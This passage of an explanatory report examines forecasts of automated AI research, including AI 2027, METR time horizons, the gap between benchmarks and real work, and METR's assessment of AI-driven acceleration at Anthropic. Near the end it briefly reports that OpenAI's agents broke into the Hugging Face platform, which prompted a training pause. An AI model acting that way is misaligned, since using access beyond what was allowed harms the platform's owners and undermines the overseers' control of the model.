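Models are improving at these tasks, though. METR rated the best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Ratings like these can't be turned into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

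## What does the gap mean for forecasts of automated AI research?

Forecasters use the time-horizon trend to predict when AI will take over AI research. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI progresses during 2027 from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. If benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work, forecasts like this may be too early. How much too early depends largely on whether the gap is growing.

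### From longer tasks to faster research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later built a mathematical forecast called the AI Futures Model. The original version extends METR's trend until AI reaches the time horizon of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. In the model, automated coding speeds up research, which produces better AI. Later, AI also surpasses people in research taste, the judgment of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and progress speeds up again.

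The benchmark gap affects the first step. Suppose an Automated Coder must handle month-long projects in a company's own code. If AI's horizon on such work is a tenth as long as on METR's tasks, its METR horizon has to reach ten months. Forecasters can allow for the gap by setting a higher target, but they don't know how high it should be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

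The original method also depends on whether the doublings speed up. Ten doublings of 3.6 months each take three years, but if the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings fits into the same three years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the setting for this effect alone can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Early evidence did not favor the fastest version. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes.

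In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues therefore gave most weight to another measure, how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. In a simple version of this method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes them twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

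This method avoids choosing a target horizon, but it needs a reliable estimate of today's speedup. Kokotajlo uses METR's second experiment as a rough lower bound. The table changes the current speedup and keeps Kokotajlo's other two estimates.

| Current coding speed, compared with no AI | Source of the estimate | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | METR's new developers | April 2030 |
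| 1.2 times | METR's returning developers | May 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR's experiment began a year before this forecast, so the first two dates are probably too late. The last date may be too early, because it relies on self-reports, which were far too optimistic in METR's first trial.

### How much delay would a gap cause?

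If time horizons are k times shorter on real work than on benchmarks but grow equally fast, they reach any given length log₂(k) doublings later on real work. Naam puts the gap at 33-fold for work inside OpenAI, or about five doublings. That is a delay of 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 35 months at the original seven-month pace.

The gap may be much smaller. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this difference is not growing quickly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a gap of that size would delay a forecast by four to six months.

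A growing gap makes a forecast more wrong than a constant one does. Suppose the gap is 33-fold today, and the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months while the horizon on real work doubles every seven. The real-work horizon would take 35 months to reach today's benchmark horizon. It would reach next year's benchmark horizon 47 months after the benchmark did, and the delay would grow by 3.4 months with each doubling. METR's study of maintainers found only weak evidence that the gap it measured was growing, so it can't settle which case applies.

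### Why research speeds up less than coding

Even if AI speeds up coding a lot, researchers still have to decide what to study, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

For example, if AI makes 40% of the work five times as fast, the whole job goes 1/(0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.5, times as fast. If that 40% took no time, the whole job would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

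OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes this problem at OpenAI itself. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor, and its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. But OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work.

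Computing power is another limit. METR's simpler model, by Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the time-horizon paper, assumes that

research output = (labor)^α × (computing power)^ζ

Kwa estimates that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35. If AI makes researchers' labor 1.5 times as productive and computing power stays the same, research output rises by only 4% to 15%.

These limits delay automation in Kwa's model but do not prevent it. Once AI can do half the work almost instantly, labor is twice as productive, and at 99% it is 100 times as productive. Kwa estimates that AI could automate 25–50% of AI research in January 2026, and the model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. The model does not use time horizons, so a benchmark gap cannot distort it in the same way, but Kwa describes most of its inputs as educated guesses.

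### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can also estimate how much AI research is accelerating from its results, by checking whether a company's models are improving faster than before. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

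METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
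| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The result also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

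METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is harder to establish than the acceleration itself, since benchmark progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that Epoch's index rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, as for other models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

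Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, according to Anthropic, that evidence could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

The wording of a summary can matter here. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low,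 but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The assessment covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that AI is getting better at messy work twice as fast. But the benchmark gap is less of a problem here than in a forecast based on time horizons. Anthropic's staff built these models through real research, including reviews, failed experiments and repairs, so if the models improved faster because of AI, AI helped with real work.

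### How the forecasters responded

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which puts this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4%.

Kwa's formula shows why the forecasters were surprised. Even with α at 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, labor would have to be about 4.6 times as productive to make research 1.7 times as fast. AI would need to do nearly 80% of the work, far more than Kwa estimated for January. Either AI already does much more of the research than the forecasters thought, or the formula or METR's estimate is inaccurate.

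The forecasters' dates had already been moving earlier. The table shows how Kokotajlo's median dates for two milestones have changed. The later milestone, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", is roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | |
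| April 2026 | mid-2028 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | | 2027 |

The first two dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo has usually expected faster progress than the others. In August, Halstead's median for the Automated Coder was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Lifland had moved the model's date later to allow for unknown mistakes in it and a possible shortage of training data. By November, all of them thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

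Until then, progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put it at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. METR's report was the biggest reason for the November change, so the new dates depend heavily on an estimate that METR considers very uncertain. They also depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for a deliberate slowdown, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

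### Time horizons inside AI companies

Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google contradict these forecasts. For the same models at 80% success, horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's, Naam finds. For the original *AI 2027* curve, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. By Naam's ratios, the internal horizons on that date were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

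The two sets of horizons measure different things. Naam's longer horizons are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements. For the shorter ones, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked and to sort tasks by how long they would take a person. OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may step in to save time even when the agent could have finished alone.

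Some of their requests may also be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. Impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon most. If 15% of requests can't succeed, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Under the simplified formula p = h/(h + t), that shortens the 80% horizon by 75%, but the 50% horizon by only 30%.

The 50% horizon is therefore a fairer comparison. In November, OpenAI published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The first two rows below show how often agents finished tasks without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows come from fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of each time range.

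| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are very few to fit a curve to, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the measured range. Still, the 80% horizon hardly changed in seven months, which supports one part of Naam's argument, that reliability is improving much more slowly than forecasts assume. But the 50% horizon's doubling time was about five months, not much longer than METR's 3.6 months.

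METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, is still 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data, although researchers may have used weaker models for some of the tasks in that data. If OpenAI's internal horizon doubles every five months, it will take another 21 months to reach 40 hours.

AI agents with a short time horizon can speed up research a lot, because people can help them. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who steps in once can still save most of a day. Naam's figures are better evidence of when AI could do research alone, while METR's assessment is better evidence of how much AI already helps. The two also cover different companies, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

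The success rate also varies by type of work. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Such weak spots could keep research as a whole from speeding up, and OpenAI still calls people central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

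Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. People inside AI companies, at least, have quickly changed how they work. The median OpenAI researcher by agent use went from using agents modestly in January to using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August.

Organizations can still slow research down by choice. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model again, and the computing power allocated to that work fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.
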